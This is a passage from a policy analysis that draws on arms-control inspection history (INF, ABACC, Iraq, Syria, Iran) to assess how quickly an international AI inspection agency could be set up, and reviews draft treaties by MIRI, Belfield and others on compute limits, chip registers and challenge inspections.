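Democracy, the usual explanation for this success, cannot fully account for it, because generals signed the first agreement. Nuclear Engineering International traces the rapprochement to the 1960s and 1970s, when the rivalry was intense but both countries disliked the international non-proliferation rules. Their shared dislike of the rules gave them a reason to set up their own system. The United States and China might similarly prefer inspecting each other to admitting officials from a UN agency.

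On 13 December 1991, five months after founding ABACC, Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement with it and the IAEA that brought in IAEA inspectors as well. Their task was easier than the one the United States and China would face, because neither Argentina nor Brazil had nuclear weapons to give up.

### How long two countries needed

| Years counted from | To agreed text | To entry into force | To first inspection | Same pace for AI from end of 2026 |
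|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF: first talks, November 1981 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 | Mid-2033 |
| INF: talks resume, March 1985 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | Spring 2030 |
| New START: first meeting, April 2009 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | End of 2028 |
| ABACC: joint declaration, November 1985 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6 to 7 | 2033 |
| ABACC: inspections agreed in principle, November 1990 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1 to 2 | 2028 |

New START is a poor guide to talks between the United States and China, because the two countries have no earlier inspection system to renew. NTI points out that China has never joined any agreement that limits its strategic nuclear weapons. The INF talks are a closer comparison, because two governments that were suspicious of each other had to invent most of the inspection rules. If US-Chinese talks took as long as the INF process did, counted from 1981, they would miss the end of 2031 by about a year and a half.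 The United States and the Soviet Union spent most of that time on positions that neither expected the other to accept, and on 15 months without any talks.

Once both leaders wanted a treaty, it took only 14 months to get from the Soviet draft of April 1987 to the first inspection. At the pace of the talks that resumed in 1985, American and Chinese negotiators could start as late as September 2028 and still have inspectors at work by the end of 2031. The date of an agreement would therefore depend mainly on when, or whether, both governments wanted one.

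### What a two-party treaty leaves out

Allies were not much of an obstacle to the missile treaty. Three days after it was signed, the five European countries where the American missiles stood signed an agreement to admit Soviet inspectors. West Germany owned some shorter-range missiles that the treaty could not cover, so Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised separately to scrap them. Washington could probably make similar arrangements for American-owned data centres abroad.

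Countries outside the two alliances were harder to deal with. By 2012 at least ten other states, including China, India and Iran, had missiles of the kind the United States and Russia had given up. Putin had complained about other countries' missiles in 2007 and proposed a worldwide ban, but neither country pursued it seriously. When the United States left the treaty in 2019, it mainly complained that Russia had deployed a banned cruise missile, but it also objected that the treaty left China free to build such weapons.

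The missile treaties also had no permanent staff of their own. Joint commissions of American and Russian officials dealt with disputes, and the New START commission stopped working when Russia stopped attending. Other governments had to rely on the two countries' accounts of what inspectors had found. The INF ban had no end date, but its inspections ended in 2001, as planned. When the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the ban, no inspector had the right to investigate.

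A two-party system is also fragile, because either side can end it alone. When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA continued to inspect other countries, but when Russia shut out American inspectors, the inspections between the two countries stopped altogether. Hostility does not always end inspections. INF inspections began during the Cold War and outlived the Soviet Union, whose successors Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over its duties. ABACC has lasted 35 years. Its secretariat may have helped, but it has also helped that Argentina and Brazil have had no quarrel as serious as the war in Ukraine.

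### If the United States and China began alone

The case for starting with these two countries is that most frontier AI development happens there, so a treaty between them would cover most of what inspectors need to see. It would require two ratifications instead of dozens. Each government could use its own experts and would see the evidence directly instead of relying on an agency it might not trust.

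The objection to a two-party agreement is that other states would stay outside it and might catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take this seriously, even though they want the United States and China to lead the agreement they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also consider two-party inspections insufficient for AI and favour a new international organisation.

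Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the problem worse. Companies in both countries have released some, including DeepSeek-R1 from China and gpt-oss-120B from the United States. A treaty between the two countries could stop their companies from releasing more capable models, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. Developers in other countries could keep improving those copies, and inspectors in American and Chinese data centres would not see that work.

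Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join if the United States and China lead, partly to gain access to AI infrastructure and partly to avoid sanctions. That is plausible for countries that depend on either power for chips, but less so for one that sees a chance to overtake them. The objection is therefore stronger against stopping at two countries than against starting with them. As long as other countries remain some way behind, a treaty covering the two leaders would slow the most advanced work, and its inspectors would gain experience that a larger body could use.

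The missile inspections did spread this way. In November 1990, less than two and a half years after the first American team landed in Moscow, 22 states signed a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that also relied on on-site inspections. The On-Site Inspection Agency was already training for it. But those states belonged to two alliances led by the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Cold War was ending. An American-Chinese AI treaty would have to expand about as fast, in worse conditions, to fit within the couple of years that Scher and colleagues allow.

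## Inspectors admitted under pressure: Iraq, Syria and Iran

Even New START, the fastest of the missile treaties, took two years from the first meeting to the first inspection. Inspectors have arrived much sooner when powerful governments forced a weaker one to admit them. They entered Iraq in 1991 less than six weeks after the Security Council ordered it to accept them, and Syria in 2013 less than three weeks after its government joined the chemical weapons treaty. Iran, under heavy sanctions, negotiated for about two years but then accepted some of the closest inspection any government has agreed to. Nobody could put the United States or China under comparable pressure, so these cases are useful for planning an AI agency only if the speed also had other causes.

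### Iraq: from resolution to inspection in 41 days

In February 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April, offered Iraq a formal ceasefire if it gave up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and any work on nuclear weapons. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it possessed, and inspectors would supervise the destruction. Other countries could not buy Iraqi oil until the Council agreed that Iraq had met these terms. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose duties on a state in response to a threat to peace. Iraq accepted the terms on 6 April.

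The Council gave the nuclear inspections to the IAEA and created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) for the rest. The IAEA had a planning team of six by mid-April and sent 35 inspectors to Iraq on 14 May. UNSCOM, which had at most a dozen officers and experts at its headquarters, began its first inspection on 9 June. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, attributes the IAEA's earlier start to its inspectors having worked together before, while the new UN teams had to train first. Still, UNSCOM did not exist in March, and it started less than four weeks after the IAEA, which had been inspecting for almost thirty years.

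UNSCOM managed this by borrowing most of its inspectors from national laboratories and from the delegations at the chemical weapons talks in Geneva, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq’s proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), an official history by the body that replaced UNSCOM. Their governments usually kept paying them. The Council made Iraq liable for the other costs, but Iraqi money fell short, and UNSCOM relied on donations until it began receiving a share of Iraq's oil revenue in 1996.

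The inspectors' powers went far beyond those in any treaty. They could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, interview officials, copy any record, take photographs from the air and send samples abroad. Iraqi officials usually did not know which site the inspectors had chosen until the team arrived at the gate.

### What UNSCOM found, and how it ended

Iraq began obstructing the inspectors within weeks. In June 1991 guards kept an IAEA team out of a military camp while lorries left by another exit. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw the convoy, and two others chased it by car. They photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying equipment for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September Iraqi officials held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to hand back documents about the nuclear weapons programme. They let the team go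 after the Council's president threatened enforcement.

These were successes, but Iraq often benefited from delaying inspectors. In July 1992 it kept them out of the Ministry of Agriculture for about three weeks, and what they found once inside suggested that someone had removed material. Iraq also denied having a biological weapons programme until July 1995, when UNSCOM's evidence forced it to admit one. It admitted putting germs into weapons only after Hussein Kamel, the general who had run its weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere, but it still took more than four years and Kamel's defection to get these admissions.

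By March 1998, according to the UN (1998), UNSCOM had overseen the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, some of them empty, and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. It also had Iraq's main germ weapons plant demolished. The Security Council had originally allowed 45 days to plan this work and another 45 to complete it. The inspections went on for seven years partly because Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and then could not prove they were gone. An AI company that deleted a banned model without witnesses would have the same trouble proving it was gone.

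UNMOVIC later concluded that the resolution's lack of detail had also left it open to challenge, because inspectors could go anywhere but had to respect Iraq's sovereignty. In late 1997 Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American staff and declared eight presidential sites off limits. According to a UN chronology, Secretary-General Kofi Annan won access to the sites in February 1998, but Iraq stopped co-operating again later that year. The inspectors left on 16 December, and the United States and Britain began bombing the same day.

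Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying, and early in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi leaders. UNSCOM had depended on governments for intelligence and staff. According to the official history, it was sometimes hard to show that borrowed staff answered only to the commission. An AI inspectorate staffed by people on loan from American or Chinese laboratories would face the same suspicion.

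In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which employed its own staff and accepted intelligence from governments but gave none in return. France, Russia and China abstained, the Washington Institute notes, and Iraq kept the new body out for three years. Iraq agreed to admit the inspectors in November 2002, when American forces were gathering for an invasion, and inspections resumed 19 days after a new Council resolution. By March 2003 the inspectors had found no stockpiles of banned weapons and wanted several more months. The United States and Britain invaded without giving them that time, and their own search found no stockpiles either. Iraq had admitted the inspectors under the threat of war, but that threat also let Washington decide when inspections would end.

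### Syria: inspections before the treaty was in force

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. President Obama threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's main ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. On 14 September Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate its chemical weapons.

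A new member is normally bound 30 days after joining, which for Syria meant 14 October. Syria avoided the wait by declaring that it would apply the convention provisionally. The convention has no clause allowing this, but no other member objected. On 27 September, the OPCW Executive Council's decision *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) confirmed that the convention applied to Syria immediately, and the Security Council unanimously endorsed the decision that day. The first team reached Damascus on 1 October, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Thirty-Third Meeting* (2013). That was 17 days after Syria joined and 13 days before the convention formally bound it.

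The decision gave inspectors an "immediate and unfettered right to inspect any and all sites" in Syria. Any member of the convention could name a suspicious place, and the OPCW then had to inspect it unless its director-general thought this unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. This was much easier than requesting a challenge inspection. The members also wrote into the decision that it created no precedent, evidently because they did not want anyone to use the same procedure against them.

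Within nine months Syria had shipped out about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals during a civil war, but it had not declared everything. By October 2024 it had amended its declaration 20 times, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. The OPCW's experts had identified 26 problems with the declaration, and the OPCW (2026) reported that 19 were still unresolved and involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

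The inspectors' suspicions were right, but they could not confirm them while Bashar al-Assad was in power. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government began to help. Its UN representative said in Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) that it had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used in Ghouta. By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 of the bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Inspectors had needed more than twelve years to find weapons that take up space and leave chemical traces, and a hostile government could hide a copy of an AI model far more easily.

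### Iran: two years to a deal, nearly three more until the United States left

Iran had been a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, so the IAEA already had inspectors there. In 2002 an exile group revealed undeclared nuclear sites in Iran, and the Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. By 2013 American and European sanctions had roughly halved Iran's oil exports. On 24 November that year, Iran reached an interim accord with the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany. Iran limited its uranium enrichment in return for some sanctions relief, and from 20 January 2014 it let inspectors into its two main enrichment sites every day.

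The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed on 14 July 2015. It took effect on 16 January 2016, once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had dismantled most of its enrichment machines and given up most of its enriched uranium. Iran also began to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally.

The agreement set a deadline for settling disputes about access, which inspectors had lacked in North Korea. If the IAEA suspected banned work at an undeclared site and Iran would not let inspectors in, the two had 14 days to find a solution. A commission made up of Iran, the other six countries and the European Union then had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it, for a total of 24 days. Five of the eight votes were enough, so the United States and the Europeans could outvote Iran even if Russia and China sided with it.

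Critics complained that Iran could clean up a small site in 24 days. Supporters answered that traces of uranium would remain, which was true of enrichment but not of every kind of weapons research. An AI agency might have much less time to settle such a dispute. The agreement was meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Brundage suggests in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that the equivalent interval for AI could be hours or even seconds, though it might also be months. A 24-day procedure would be of little use unless the interval is months long.

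President Obama had concluded the agreement as a political commitment and did not ask the Senate to approve it as a treaty. That saved time, but it also let President Trump withdraw on his own authority. He did so on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the agreed limits. Trump argued that the deal gave Iran too much and that its inspections were too weak. The United States restored its sanctions, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the limits in stages. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had never ratified, and in 2022 it removed some of the IAEA's cameras.

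By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level needed for a bomb. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States soon joined in and bombed the main enrichment sites. Inspectors have not returned to those sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). In November Iran told the agency that the security situation made talks about resuming inspections impossible (APA, *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab*, 2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous three months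 had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The IAEA cannot say where the 440 kilograms are.

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible confused cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran's safeguards agreement still obliges it to admit inspectors, and it had been restricting them for years before the attacks. But the attacks gave it a stronger motive to keep them out, because a government that expects more bombing will worry that inspection reports could help an enemy choose targets. Brundage points out that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings about it.

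### What made these inspections quick

| Case | Duty imposed or accepted | Inspectors at work | Days | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | 3 April 1991 | 14 May 1991 | 41 | IAEA |
| Iraq, chemical | 3 April 1991 | 9 June 1991 | 67 | UNSCOM, newly created |
| Iraq, return | 8 November 2002 | 27 November 2002 | 19 | UNMOVIC and IAEA |
| Syria | 14 September 2013 | 1 October 2013 | 17 | OPCW |
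| Iran, interim accord | 24 November 2013 | 20 January 2014 | 57 | IAEA |
| Iran, full agreement | 14 July 2015 | 16 January 2016 | 186 | IAEA |

Iraq suggests that an existing secretariat saves some time, but not much. UNSCOM, which was new, needed only 26 days more than the IAEA to start inspecting. Its teams could work out most of their procedures during the first visits because Iraq had no say in them. The OPCW's preparatory commission took four years, partly because every signatory had a say. If a few governments agreed on AI inspections and lent inspectors, hiring and training would probably not delay the first visit by years.

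Having a single target mattered more, because the governments that demanded inspections in Iraq, Syria and Iran did not have to open any of their own sites in return. They had no trade secrets to protect, no ratifications to wait for and no companies of their own to persuade. They therefore skipped nearly all the slow stages of the chemical weapons treaty. An agency that inspected American and Chinese data centres would have to go through most of those stages.

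The third condition was agreement among the great powers, and inspections suffered when it broke down. France, Russia and China lost patience with the sanctions on Iraq during the 1990s, and Iraq found it easier to defy a divided Security Council. Russia helped to disarm Syria in 2013 but later protected it, vetoing in November 2017 the renewal of an international investigation that had just blamed Syria for a sarin attack. The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran.

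Some of this could carry over to AI. Governments could lend experts, and willing states could apply a treaty provisionally, as Syria did, so that inspections could begin before it entered into force. Pressure could also work against third countries if the United States and China had already accepted inspections. A country that depended on imported chips would find it hard to refuse both of them, which partly answers the worry that others would catch up while the two leaders held back. But Iraq and Syria both went on hiding weapons after admitting inspectors, so an agency should expect the same from any country that admits it under pressure.

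### Could the Security Council create an AI inspectorate?

In theory, the Security Council could quickly declare uncontrolled AI development a threat to peace, set up an inspection body and order every state to admit it. All UN members have promised to carry out the Council's decisions, so no state would have to ratify anything. The Council has imposed general duties on all states before. In September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it ordered them to stop the financing of terrorism, and in 2004 it ordered them to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Both resolutions required governments to pass laws and asked them to report on their progress, but neither provided for inspectors.

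A Security Council resolution needs the votes of nine of the 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on binding measures under Chapter VII. The United States and China could therefore each veto an order to inspect their own data centres. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, can only make recommendations.

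The Council could exempt the permanent members, but then the inspectorate would miss most of the sites that matter. Other governments would also resent the exemption, as many resent the nuclear powers' exemption from full IAEA inspection. Even an order to inspect a single smaller state could fail if a friendly permanent member vetoed it.

A Security Council resolution would be more useful if Washington and Beijing had already agreed to be inspected. It could then replace ratification, which is slow. The American president could vote for it without the approval of two thirds of the Senate, although Congress would probably still have to legislate. The resolution might also last longer than an ordinary executive agreement because, unless it had an end date, any permanent member could veto its repeal. The United States and Britain kept sanctions on Iraq in place for years in this way. However,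 a permanent member could still turn inspectors away and veto any penalty.

The Iran agreement included a solution to that last problem, at least for states without a veto. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a single permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September, although Russia and China called the move invalid. An AI agreement could use the same procedure to cut off a violator's supply of chips. It would not work against the United States, which could ignore the decision and whose companies design most of the chips. It would probably also work less well against China every year as Chinese companies learn to make their own.

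The Council discussed AI at a meeting in September 2026, but a resolution of this kind would first need the two governments' consent. Inspectors could be at work within months if both agreed. Otherwise, the Council could at most send inspectors to countries that none of its five permanent members wanted to protect.

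## Draft designs for an AI inspection agency

If the United States and China agreed to inspections, they would need a text to sign. People outside government have been proposing designs since 2023. That May, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), with the power to inspect systems and require audits. The UN Secretary-General and the Pope were among those who made similar calls, but Belfield points out that nobody had yet worked out a substantive proposal. Several later designs are detailed.

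### A limit on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published the most complete draft agreement in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such an AI, so the draft limits the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that chips perform.

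Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³. These limits are low. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the maximum. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the maximum.

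The draft also limits hardware. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep it at a site that the state had declared. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would notice the rule. The drafters chose the number by working out how long an illegal run would take:

*time needed = operations in the run ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)*

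An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives these times:

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²² (approval needed) | Time to reach 10²⁴ (banned) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours |

Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit would need two years to train a banned model, which leaves time to detect it. A large data centre could do it in an afternoon, before any inspector could get there. The draft therefore relies mainly on continuous monitoring at declared sites, by resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements or other means. If monitoring can't give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off.

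A fixed limit would not work for long, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for a little over four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take fewer than 10²², and its developer would not even have to report it. The draft lets officials lower the limits and bans research that would make training more efficient or produce better AI chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers to check compliance. The drafters think this is feasible because the top companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. But inspectors would find it much harder to show that nobody was working on a better algorithm than to count chips.

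### Clauses from older treaties

Most of the draft's provisions have a precedent, though the drafters often changed the terms:

| Provision | Main precedent | What the draft changes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum size of a training run | 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons | Counts computation instead of explosive power |
| Register of chip clusters | 1991 START treaty; 1922 Washington naval treaty | Due within 120 days, then every 90 days |
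| Monitoring of chip factories | INF gate monitoring | Follows each chip until it reaches a declared site |
| No exports to non-members | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Covers chips and the machines that make them |
| No interference with national technical means | 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Very little |
| Challenge inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention | The council must approve each one |
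| Protection of commercial secrets | The IAEA's 1971 model agreement | The United States and China still receive everything |
| Answering an accusation | Chemical Weapons Convention (10 days) | 5 days |
| Leaving the agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention (90 days' notice) | 12 months' notice, and the state gives up its chips |

The drafters caution that a precedent shows only that governments have accepted something similar before, not that it would work for AI. Their change to the chemical weapons rule on challenge inspections removes much of what made that rule strong.

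### Who can order an inspection

Any state could join, but the Executive Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body under a director-general would set standards, collect declarations and coordinate inspections. The two council members would pay for it, and either could veto its decisions.

The council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus, and nothing in the draft stops a member from voting on its own case. The United States could block an inspection of a suspected site in Nevada, and China could block one in Guizhou. Challenge inspections would therefore be binding on every member except the United States and China, which have the most to inspect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state has no vote on whether an inspection goes ahead.

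If the council approved an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to let the team in, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. The accuser and the accused would both have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. To encourage insiders to come forward, the draft would also require members to treat non-disclosure agreements as void when someone reports hidden chips, and to offer asylum to informants and their families. Fear of exposing intelligence sources has discouraged challenges under the chemical treaty, and a government that could cite a witness might avoid that problem.

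Routine checks would be much stricter. For any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, so either could block it. IAEA and OPCW inspectors can report a breach, but they cannot stop a factory from starting production. An American president would have to tell companies that a Chinese official could block a training run in the United States.

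The institute, usually known as MIRI, has written a separate treaty for an International Superintelligence Agency, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty sets the same limits on training but would create a more conventional international body with its own inspectors. The agency's council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for states elected to two-year terms. A majority could order a challenge inspection, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. If the agency did not respond within 30 days to notice of a permitted training run, the run could begin.

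On paper, MIRI's treaty is much closer to an agency with binding inspection rights. It would also be harder to ratify, because eight governments could send inspectors into an American data centre even if the United States objected. The lack of a veto helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, and it might deter both the United States and China now.

Taiwan is a problem for either text. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, but China regards the island as its own territory and would not accept it as an ordinary member. The November agreement suggests copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

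### Secrets, refusal and force

Under the November draft, companies would show their training code and data to inspectors under supervision, and inspectors could not take data or storage devices off the site. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. A Japanese company would therefore be opening its records to both governments, and an American company would in effect be sharing its training code with the Chinese government. The drafters expect, probably rightly, that each government would insist on doing its own analysis. Companies would reveal less than this suggests, because permitted training runs could use only methods on an approved list. Still, few companies would prefer this to MIRI's other text, under which the agency keeps such information to itself unless it finds a violation.

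Some refusals would have immediate consequences. The technical body could reject a training run if the company would not show its data, and a cluster's chips would have to stay off if inspectors could not establish what it was doing. This improves on the nuclear and chemical treaties, under which a state can keep inspectors out and continue its work while diplomats argue.

If a state refused to switch off its chips, another member could complain, and the accused state would have five days to explain itself. The council could demand more monitoring, order the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. But because the council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

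The draft would let any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. These are meant as a last resort, and the council would review them afterwards. Other members would agree in advance not to retaliate. The drafters argue that states would act this way in any case, and that writing it down makes the threat clearer and limits abuse.

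The legal basis is doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right applies to an armed attack, and few lawyers would count a training run as one. The Charter also overrides other treaties, and a state that never joined the draft treaty would not be bound by its promise not to retaliate. The political obstacles may be worse, because to ratify the text the US Senate would have to accept that China might lawfully destroy an American data centre.

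The rules on withdrawal go further than those of earlier treaties. A departing state would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment during its twelve-month notice period. North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the drafters good reason to want this, but they admit that it is hard to enforce. One alternative they mention is for American and Chinese officials to install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently shut the centres down.

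### Belfield's gradual route

Belfield's plan, written in 2024 and posted online in July 2025, would create an International AI Agency to make large training runs safer, not to ban them, and to spread the benefits. The agency would grow out of work that governments had already begun. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI, would first evaluate a new generation of models. The institutes would then share data and methods, and governments would turn the best of these into common standards at international AI summits.

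The agency would start checking compliance only after that, first by comparing companies' published safety policies with what they did. It would later add remote signals showing whether chips were in use without revealing what they were computing. In the fifth and last phase, it would try out audits and inspections of the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring.

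This route is easier to begin because it requires little of governments at the start, but it postpones the hardest question, which is whether to grant inspectors a right of entry. Governments could complete the first four phases without granting one. Belfield expects the institutions to take "years or decades" to build and describes on-site inspection as a long-term goal, as it was for the IAEA.

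China would probably not join. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely, because of the general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese anger over export controls on chips, and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could inspect data centres in Britain or Japan fairly soon if its members wanted it to. But it would give American officials no information about training runs in China, which worry them much more.

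### Does the nuclear model fit?

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" argue that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about the danger of AI. Belfield replies that the main governments already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will provide better evidence. The critics also exaggerate how much governments agreed in the 1950s, when the IAEA's board was divided over safeguards.

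Another criticism is that AI is software, which inspectors cannot weigh or seal like uranium. Belfield answers that although a finished model may be intangible, training one takes a large facility and scarce equipment, as enriching uranium does. The comparison is sound for the largest training runs, but it will become less so if the computation needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, since the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink in that way. An AI agency would have to keep revising what it inspects, and its members could disagree over each revision.

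Belfield points out that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable, though some critics say it has failed in its own field. Its record is fairly good for states that promised not to build nuclear weapons, despite Iraq and North Korea. But an AI agency would mainly need to inspect the countries that lead in AI, and the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for that. The November draft borrows more from the Convention than talk of an "IAEA for AI" suggests, but drops the rule that makes the Convention binding on the great powers.

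### What members would get in return

The IAEA could offer reactors and fuel to states that accepted safeguards. It is less obvious what an AI agency would offer, because customers in most countries can already pay to use a model or rent computing power.

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could run the agreement because their companies control the key steps in production. It would cover less than 1% of high-end chips, so ordinary trade in electronics would continue. Stockpiling would not help a country for long, since each new generation of chips soon makes the last one uncompetitive. A first register of who owned these chips would need reports from only six companies, including Nvidia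 and TSMC.

This is a better bargaining position than the IAEA had when the two superpowers were supplying friendly countries directly. Five governments with similar interests might cooperate more reliably than the superpowers did, although any American president could still sell chips to a favoured country without conditions. The offer would appeal most to countries that import their chips. The United States already has everything on offer, and China has less to gain each year as Chinese companies improve their own chips.

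Critics could object that, under the same arrangement, an agency would protect whoever is already ahead. Belfield concedes that a chip agreement could look as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. The reply is that export controls already shut some countries out, and an agreement would at least give them a way back in. This is fair while the controls last, but it will not persuade a government that objects to the controls themselves.

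The November draft is more open to this complaint. The United States and China would hold the only seats on the council, see everyone's information, and decide together who could buy chipmaking equipment. The drafters reply that no agreement could work without these two countries, that negotiators could add other council members, and that the leaders would have to stop as well. The leaders would still keep an advantage, because companies could go on selling access to models they had trained before the agreement, while newcomers could not lawfully train anything as large. A council with elected members, as in MIRI's other treaty, would give other countries more say but would not remove that advantage.

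### Permission to train

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 before writing their own. Most of these use a computation threshold, but the thresholds vary widely. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would begin regulating at 10²¹ operations, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher. Some proposals would let only a joint international laboratory train the largest models. Under Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, only such a laboratory could train models above 10²³ operations, and it could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵.

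The proposals also differ in legal form. Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify whole countries and leave national regulators to police companies. Trade in AI products with countries that failed certification would be restricted. Others favour a framework convention, in which states first accept general duties and negotiate the details later in protocols. The UN climate convention, which worked this way, took effect in 1994, but its first protocol with binding targets, Kyoto, did not take effect until 2005. A framework convention on AI might likewise be signed quickly but leave inspections for the 2030s. Some researchers think any treaty is unrealistic for now and would rather strengthen voluntary standards and existing forums, which would not give inspectors any right of entry.

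Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. Above a threshold set by the AI safety institutes, a developer could continue development only if the institutes judged the risk acceptable. Institute staff would periodically examine the model's inner workings during training, and accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make sure development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones.

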